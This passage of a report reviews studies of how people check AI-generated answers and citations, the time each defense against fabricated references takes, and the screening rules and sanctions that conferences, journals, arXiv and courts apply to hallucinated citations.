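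The editing measure also counts all changes, whether or not they correct an error. It can't distinguish someone who checked a sentence and found it accurate from someone who never checked, because neither would edit it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing through the tasks without touching the interface, so the sample lacks some of the people least inclined to check.

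### Passages, full articles and explanations

Simpler aids can change what people accept. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 members of the public 15 short answers that a model had drawn from three news articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer claimed a 70% drop in predator sightings, when the article had reported that feeding predators elsewhere cut their raids on the nests of a rare grouse from 53% to 22%.

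A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the rest read another model's explanation of it.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
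| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who accepted every answer would have been right 70% of the time. The last row, which follows from the two rows above it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, shows a much larger difference. People who read the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues report the same pattern as very large effect sizes, with a d of 1.18 between the explanation and the full article and 1.78 between the explanation and the paragraphs.

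By the same calculation, people who saw the paragraphs also rejected more of the right answers, about 16% compared with 9% for those with the full article. Three paragraphs may not contain all the evidence for a summary or a list, and some people seem to have rejected whatever they couldn't confirm.

The test was somewhat unfair to explanations because the AI that wrote them was prompted to justify each answer. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The AI sometimes disputed the answer anyway. A model instructed to look for faults might do better, though an explanation that ends in a verdict still encourages people to accept that verdict.

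Irons and colleagues measured how long people took but set no time limit. They also excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the aid, so the results show how well each aid works for people who use it, but not how many people would use it.

### Ten minutes or thirty

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay as members of a city council deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the town's water. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability to work from. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available during the first third of the task, during the last third, throughout, or never.

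The essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's reliability, and lost points for errors such as fabrications. These are the average scores:

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late, but with 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones. This reversal is statistically significant overall, but the individual differences between the 30-minute groups are not.

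More time helped people much less if they had started with the chatbot. The extra 20 minutes added three points for people who never had the chatbot and just over one for those who had it throughout. This second group also looked at few additional documents while writing. A longer deadline may therefore do little for people who begin with a model's answer, because they don't use the extra time to go back to the sources.

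The result closest to citation checking comes from a questionnaire after the task, where people rated how trustworthy each document was. Among those given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged 34.0% of the documents correctly, compared with 44.3% for people without it. But when Zhi and colleagues tested the chatbot themselves, they found no case of it misrepresenting a document, so participants probably had few such errors to catch.

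In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues also varied time pressure, while people solved logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds of help were most useful, and people who tended to accept wrong advice used the help differently from the others. Swaroop and colleagues point out that relying on the AI saves time and can be the right choice when the AI is likely to be correct. That is reasonable for puzzles and many everyday questions, but risky for a reference that a model has written from memory on an obscure subject.

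Neither experiment involved checking citations. No study seems to have measured how many fabricated references people miss in a bibliography under different deadlines, so the effect of time on that task is inferred from other tasks.

### Why citations can raise trust and still reduce errors

Most readers see a citation without opening it, and its presence alone can affect them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant pages from a web search, and others got citations to pages that belonged to other participants' questions.

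People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations had no more effect than one. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and checking in this study meant only hovering over the citation number to see a web address. When participants checked random citations, their average trust rating was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). People who checked may already have been more suspicious, but the result suggests that irrelevant citations raise trust mainly when nobody checks them.

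Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, seem at first to have found the opposite. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether skin or lungs contain a higher percentage of water, with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. These are the shares who gave the same answer as the chatbot:

| Chatbot's response | When it was right | When it was wrong |
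|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both, as in the study of news articles.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer, and planted no wrong ones. Kim and colleagues recorded which answer people chose, and their links led to real, relevant pages that mostly had the correct information. Ratings rose in Kim's study too, as they had in Ding's. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. So links can make people more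 confident in general and still lead some of them away from a wrong answer.

When the chatbot was wrong and gave links, people opened them a quarter of the time, and these cases account for slightly more than half of that correction. People who clicked were still right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of person who does. Those who clicked took an average of 2.11 minutes per question, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't.

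A fabricated reference probably still makes readers trust a claim more, but it has no page that could contradict the claim. If it also has no link, the reader has to search for it, and a reader in a hurry is more likely to click a link than to start a search.

### Who opens the source

In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People seem to open links even less often in everyday use. The Pew Research Center, in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when the page had a summary and on 15% when it didn't. This suggests that people mostly don't open links they have no particular reason to open.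 The 1% isn't a measure of carelessness, because many of those searches were for things that hardly need checking.

Individuals differ widely from these averages. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that answered half of the questions wrong, and used a browser extension to record the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted a non-AI source for every question, and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's correctness had no measurable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check, and people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to.

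Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, but consulting another AI tool did. The choice of questions may explain this. Yazan and colleagues wrote them so that partly correct or conflicting pages would mislead a chatbot, and the same pages could mislead a person. One question was which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot wrongly answered with a species of mosquito.

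The high rate of checking in that study is probably partly due to its design, since participants had a web search button under every answer and knew that the extension was recording them. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their participants opened sources 63.8% of the time in a preliminary study that had them think aloud as they worked, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. People working alone therefore probably check less often than people in observed sessions.

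Making sources more visible does not necessarily get people to read them. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of showing a chatbot's sources: in a list behind a button, on a card that appears under the mouse, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text. The 372 participants wrote short essays on public policy and had to cite at least four sources. The display had no significant effect on trust. In the sidebar version, people hovered over source cards 33 times on average but clicked on fewer than two.

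People also cited sources they hadn't opened. Those with the cards that appear under the mouse cited 5.4 sources on average but opened sources only 1.2 times. The software let them drag a citation straight into the essay, which saved time and gave them one less occasion to read the source. The more citations the chatbot supplied, the better essays by people with the sidebar scored on combining sources, relative to essays by people who had the list behind a button. A language model gave those scores, which measure the quality of the argument, not whether the citations supported it.

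### Putting off the check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics spend half an hour on tasks they had already planned to do with a language model. The academics weighed the effort of checking an answer against how much the information mattered. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw GPT-4 in a summary where the paper had used GPT-4V and decided the difference didn't matter, but checked where the paper's data came from because that was the point of the task.

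Several people postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. This is often sensible, because most of what people read during a search never gets used. But it leaves the checking to the end of the project, when deadlines are closest, and the writer has to remember which references are still unchecked.

A successful check can also lead people to stop checking too early. One participant confirmed a quotation from ChatGPT and then accepted the next two without looking. One correct quotation is weak evidence for the others, since a model can quote one sentence correctly and invent the next. Another participant asked three times for sources in a new research area and received fabricated references in a convincing academic format, which were not in Google Scholar or on the linked pages. Sixteen people are too few for reliable rates, and an observer was watching them,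 but the study shows the kinds of decisions that experiments with assigned questions tend to miss.

### Law students and lawyers

Better tools might make up for some of the checks that people skip. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested this in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomized trial in which law students completed six legal tasks. They worked with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources; with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that does not; or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive on five of the six tasks, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

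Students' work contained more hallucinations when they used o1-preview. When they used Vincent, a legal retrieval tool, it contained about as many as when they worked without AI. This is the best evidence that retrieval reduces the errors left in a document after people have had a chance to correct them. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on extra checking, which matters when time is short. But the trial didn't compare different deadlines, and both tools are now old. The real cases the students cited also may not all have supported their points, since other legal retrieval tools have often misdescribed real decisions.

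Lawyers who file fabricated citations sometimes tell the court that they ran out of time, as in *Kaur v. Desso*, a 2025 case in a New York federal court, and *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent dispute in Kansas. Both lawyers may well have been telling the truth, but a lawyer who faces a penalty has a reason to blame a deadline. These accounts also don't show how many lawyers under the same pressure checked their citations anyway.

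Lack of time doesn't fully explain some of the best-documented cases either, because more time would have helped only if the lawyers had used it differently. Steven Howe spent six hours adding to the CoCounsel draft in *Farris*, and searching the sources for the three false quotations would have taken a few minutes. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz looked up *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but found reasons not to worry.

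### A time budget for 60 references

If a writer needs three minutes to look up a reference and compare its title, authors and other details with a catalogue record, checking 60 references takes three hours. A citation checker can shorten this if the writer looks up only the references it flags. The figures below use Claude Opus 4.7's September 2026 detection rate of 90.6% and false-positive rate of 15.4%. The two columns show a list with few fabrications and one that a model might have written from memory.

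| Average for 60 references | 2% fabricated | 35% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references in the list | 1.2 | 21 |
| Fabricated references flagged | 1.1 | 19 |
| Genuine references flagged | 9.1 | 6 |
| Time to look up the flags | 30 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Fabricated references that get through | 0.1 | 2 |

The checker saves two and a half hours on the better list, but it would miss a fabrication in about one such list in nine. On the worse list it saves an hour and three quarters but misses about two fabricated references. The remaining 30 minutes of work on the better list would be discouraging, because roughly nine in ten flags are false alarms, and a tired writer might well dismiss the real one. The calculation assumes that the writer judges every flag correctly, which none of the experiments tested.

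A spot check takes even less time, but it is likely to catch a fabricated reference only when the list contains many of them. Looking up five random references from a list of 60 takes 15 minutes. If 21 of the 60 are fabricated, the chance of finding at least one is 89%. The writer can then discard the list and build a new one from a catalogue, which is safer than repairing it. If only one is fabricated, the chance of finding it is 8%, so a clean spot check is no reason to trust the other 55.

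None of this includes checking whether the sources support the claims. At the speeds that Irons and colleagues measured, judging 60 claims would take about 46 minutes with the full articles and 33 minutes with selected paragraphs. The articles in that study were short news pieces for a general audience. Research papers and court decisions would take far longer, especially for someone who has to find the right passage first.

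### How many minutes each defense takes

The table sorts the main defenses by how much time the person using the tool needs to apply each one to the same 60 references. It leaves out checks by anyone else, such as an editor or a court clerk.

| Defense | User's time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies each reference from a catalogue | None to confirm that the work exists | Inference from the design |
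| Retrieval, with no further checking | None | Inference for the time; the law-student trial measured the errors left |
| Model explains why each claim is right | 25 minutes | Experiment, but people missed most wrong answers |
| Tool shows a passage next to each claim | 33 minutes | Experiment with short articles and no deadline |
| User looks up flagged references | 30 to 75 minutes | Arithmetic from measured error rates and an assumed three minutes each |
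| User opens a link for each answer | About an hour extra | Experiment, in which people opened links a quarter of the time |
| User looks up every reference | 3 hours | Arithmetic from the assumed three minutes each |
| Model declines when unsure | About 5 hours | Inference, if it declines half the time and finding each source takes ten minutes |

Claude Opus 4.8's place in the last row may seem harsh. It declined about half of the requests in the biomedical test, which is unusually often, and a model that declined less would be higher in the table.

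Of the approaches in the table, showing passages is the most promising for people who would otherwise check nothing, because a tool can show a passage without waiting for a click, and most people in these experiments didn't click. However, Irons and colleagues tested passages only on people who had chosen to open them, so it is still unknown how many busy users would read a passage already on the screen.

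## Checks required by courts, conferences and journals

Papers and court filings go through a set step before anyone relies on them, such as a conference's final check or a court's filing system. A check at that step does not depend on how much time the writer had. It can take three forms: a signed statement that the writer has verified the sources, automated screening with human review of the flags, or punishment when a false reference comes to light later. Of these, only screening gives the work of checking to someone other than the writer.

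### Conferences that screen

The chairs of ACL 2026 rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted because the final versions cited references that did not exist. Software flagged doubtful references, and senior organizers confirmed by hand which ones did not exist. The chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. According to a later update, the rejected papers have to go through the normal resubmission process.

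Checking this late wastes a lot of reviewing. The chairs mention that the papers no longer had to be anonymous by then, which apparently made an automated system easier to use. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references before peer review begins, according to Retraction Watch.

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, screened its 2026 papers before deciding which to accept. GPTZero had found 50 fabricated references in papers under review at ICLR, and GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that the conference had hired the company to check future submissions. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026) that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. The flagged references were in about 1,000 manuscripts.

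In a retrospective, the chairs of ICLR (2026) write that their system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, therefore checked the flags first, and the program chairs checked them again. At least three people reviewed each affected paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and gave authors a way to appeal.

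GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate. That claim and the chairs' complaint could both be true, because the tool flagged only 1.3% of the references. If a third of the flags were right, the tool would have wrongly flagged less than 1% of all references, even though two in three flags were false. Checking 9,000 flags once, at five minutes each, takes 750 hours. A conference with thousands of volunteers can manage that more easily than a small journal.

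The chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers they rejected for fabricated references. They rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for breaking rules of any kind, so the share rejected for fabricated references is at most 4%.

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS (2026) holds authors responsible for every reference and describes hallucinated citations as a violation of its Code of Conduct. This is consistent with the board's comment in January that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper, since a paper can break a rule of conduct and still have sound results. The comment drew some mockery. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, asks whether papers with hallucinated citations should be retracted or whether their authors should be allowed to correct them.

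### arXiv and the journal publishers

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, 404 Media reported. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks. Moderators must verify the evidence, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final, according to TechSpot.

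Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this is stricter enforcement of existing rules. After the year is up, some authors may submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers. arXiv usually holds all coauthors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, it would instead ask the collaboration to identify and discipline the person who posted the paper.

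Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubt is reasonable, since about four in five nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators in 2025. arXiv now uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers. Sigurðsson says such tools don't stay useful for long, because AI changes and users adapt to whatever arXiv does.

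Journal publishers are at different stages of adopting checks for invented references. Naddaf and Quill report that Frontiers has built a tool that checks for invented references and other problems, and that it flags about 5% of manuscripts, some of them incorrectly. IOP Publishing uses a tool from the company Grounded AI to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. PLOS told Retraction Watch in May that it was still exploring its options.

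Some of the tools publishers have announced look for problems other than fabricated citations. Springer Nature's, described in *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025), flags references that are irrelevant to the manuscript. A year later the company told Retraction Watch that it was "actively exploring" checks for hallucinated references. *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026) announces screening for "potential ethical issues" at nearly 2,000 journals, a phrase that could exclude invented references. Both companies told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. Editors generally make the final decision. An official at the publishers' association STM told Chemistry World that its tools only pass signals to the publishing teams.

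The consequences for a submission with a fabricated reference vary a good deal:

| Venue | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| Sage | Rejects it, or asks for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author, and usually rejects it if there are more than a few |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
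| ICLR 2026 | Rejects it, with a chance to appeal |
| ACL 2026 | Rejects it even after acceptance, but allows resubmission |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects it and bars resubmission |
| arXiv | Bans the authors for a year |

The political economy journal belongs to Taylor & Francis, so policies can differ even within one company. Its co-lead editor, Alison Johnston, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. She looks for fake references with plagiarism software, which shows where a reference only partly matches published ones, and checks the suspicious ones by hand.

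### What a lawyer's signature covers

US lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before chatbots. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, to first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". By signing, they certify that, to the best of their knowledge, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing it. The rule covers civil cases in federal trial courts. Other courts rely on similar rules or on their inherent authority to punish misconduct.

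Rule 11 doesn't mention looking up citations, so some states have moved to make that duty explicit. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would require signers to represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Demir still listed both as proposals in October 2026. California already requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output.

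The differences in wording could matter when a brief misrepresents real decisions, as the *Farris* brief did by misquoting them and reporting the opposite of one outcome. The Texas wording clearly covers false quotations and invented holdings, but a lawyer might argue that "accurately cited" in Florida means only that the name, number and page are right.

Ontario has had a similar rule since December 2024. Under Rule 4.06.1 of its Rules of Civil Procedure, a written argument must include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied every authority listed is authentic. A decision that appears on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, is presumed authentic, so a signer can usually comply with a few searches.

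People can easily sign a filing without checking it. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca signed one that he had read only for style. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from March 2026, the filings contained false authorities and a false certificate of their word count, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Scientists may be no better, since no author disclosed AI use for any of the nonexistent citations at the four supercomputing conferences that required disclosure. Requiring a signed statement may still help by warning people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, and it makes ignorance a poor excuse afterwards. Requiring a link to each decision would probably help more, because the writer, or the writer's software, would have to find the case first.

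### Sanctions

The penalties in *Couvrette* were much heavier than the earlier $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. The court fined the plaintiffs and their out-of-state lawyer $15,500, struck their briefs and permanently dismissed their claims. It also ordered that lawyer to pay more than $80,000 of the other side's legal fees. A local lawyer had to pay over $14,000 for failing to take the meaningful part in the case that the court's rules required.

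UIC Law Library describes two Alabama decisions from the next day. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, the judge suspended a lawyer from practicing in that federal district for three months and ordered the lawyer and the firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, the judge ordered a lawyer to file the court's opinion in every case in which he appeared over the next twelve months. The judge also recommended in that opinion that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice.

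Earlier in the year, the Sixth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* $15,000 each and made them reimburse the other side's fees and pay double costs. The judges had to check each citation individually.

### Whether the checks work

Court cases have kept coming despite the sanctions. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 ruling that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" and conclude that the problem will not correct itself.

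The counts don't fully support that conclusion. More people use AI each year, and judges and opponents have learned what to look for, so the number of known cases could rise even if sanctions made each lawyer more careful. Charlotin's figures also suggest some slowing later in 2026. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many filings contain false citations, including undetected ones, and comparing courts that punish severely with courts that don't.

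Heavier penalties may not prevent many fabricated citations, because they deter only people who know they are taking a risk. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent cases, and some lawyers have plainly believed their citations were real. A warning when they file would probably help these people more than a larger fine on someone else.

There is hardly any evidence on whether signed statements work. Florida's rule is too new to judge. The number of Canadian decisions flagging citations to nonexistent cases rose sharply in 2025, the first full year of Ontario's rule, but that count covers the whole country, not just Ontario.

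Screening removes some fabrications, because organizers reject papers with confirmed ones. Sakai and colleagues found more than 100 affected papers in the main and secondary proceedings of EMNLP 2025, a sister conference of ACL. The next year, the ACL chairs removed a similar number before publication. The conferences and methods differ, but the similarity suggests that ACL would have published about as many affected papers as EMNLP without the check, and that authors hadn't yet become much more careful.

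The closest thing to before-and-after data for journals comes from Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI. He told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, and they infer that publishers catch a large proportion of them. Shockman sells the tool. The inference is also doubtful because editors reject many weak manuscripts for other reasons, and fabricated references may be concentrated in those. When researchers followed bioRxiv preprints that reached a journal, about 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. Both findings could be true if journals mostly reject bad papers and rarely fix the references in the ones they accept.

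A fairer test would run the same checker on papers a conference published before and after it began screening. No venue seems to have published such a comparison. Making one should take little work, since Russinovich and colleagues have released the software they used to audit ICLR and three other conferences.

### False accusations

An author can lose a publication or a year's access to arXiv because of a wrong flag. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, but 22 had references to genuine publications. The other 13 remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages. This and the translated titles at ICLR suggest that authors who cite non-English work are more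 likely to be wrongly accused.

ICLR requires people to confirm each flag from its detection tools before anyone acts on it, and arXiv requires "incontrovertible" evidence. Human review helps a great deal, but it cannot resolve every case. In the corrected audit of survey papers, İlter still could not determine whether four references existed. A fair rule would give authors the benefit of the doubt in such cases and let them produce the source. Authors need time to appeal, which is another reason to screen early.

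Even a correct flag can lead to a penalty that seems too harsh. In January the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a garbled reference to one of his preprints in a dental journal paper. A coauthor said the reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion that slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected it in March, but the same error might have led to a ban at arXiv.

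### What should count

Venues also differ in which citation errors they look for. ACL rejected papers that cited nonexistent work, while ICLR's definition also included "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", so the same paper could pass at one conference and fail at the other. Lexis, a legal publisher, plans to tell readers whether a suspect citation in an opinion involves an invented case, a real citation under the wrong name, a false quotation or a false holding.

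The dispute over punishment is mostly about how much a reference matters. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, partly because this would make other authors more careful. Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction may be more proportionate when one or two incidental references are false. Naddaf and Quill report that Resnik and Hosseini would treat false references as research misconduct if the references serve as data, as in a review article. PLOS leaves that judgment to universities, because misconduct requires intent.

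For checks before publication, it seems best to define fabrication narrowly, as citing a work that does not exist. That error is the easiest to confirm and the hardest to excuse, and editors can return lesser errors for correction. A retraction comes later and affects readers who have already relied on the paper, so it makes more sense at that stage to consider what the reference was for.

### People without a lawyer or a database

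Rules on verification are hardest on people who represent themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions and disclosure rules were not designed for these litigants. Someone who faces a large fine and has no reliable way to check a citation may stop using AI, while law firms keep both their AI tools and their legal databases. Hiring a lawyer might become the cheaper option, which would remove much of the reason for using AI.

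If courts excuse these litigants from checking citations, the opponent or the judge has to do it instead. A reasonable compromise would be to require only the checks people can do for free. In the US, people can check for free whether most published decisions exist, but often not whether the cited page is correct or the decision is still good law.

Liu and colleagues propose free public access to all US case law, along with court guidance that teaches people without lawyers about the risks of AI and how to verify a citation. Open data would also reduce false alarms from automated checkers, which clerks could then use to screen filings as they arrive, much as conferences screen papers.

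Even if the text of every opinion were released, it would not include the commercial publishers' page numbers. Canadian courts avoid this problem by numbering the paragraphs of their decisions and giving each decision a citation that doesn't depend on any publisher.
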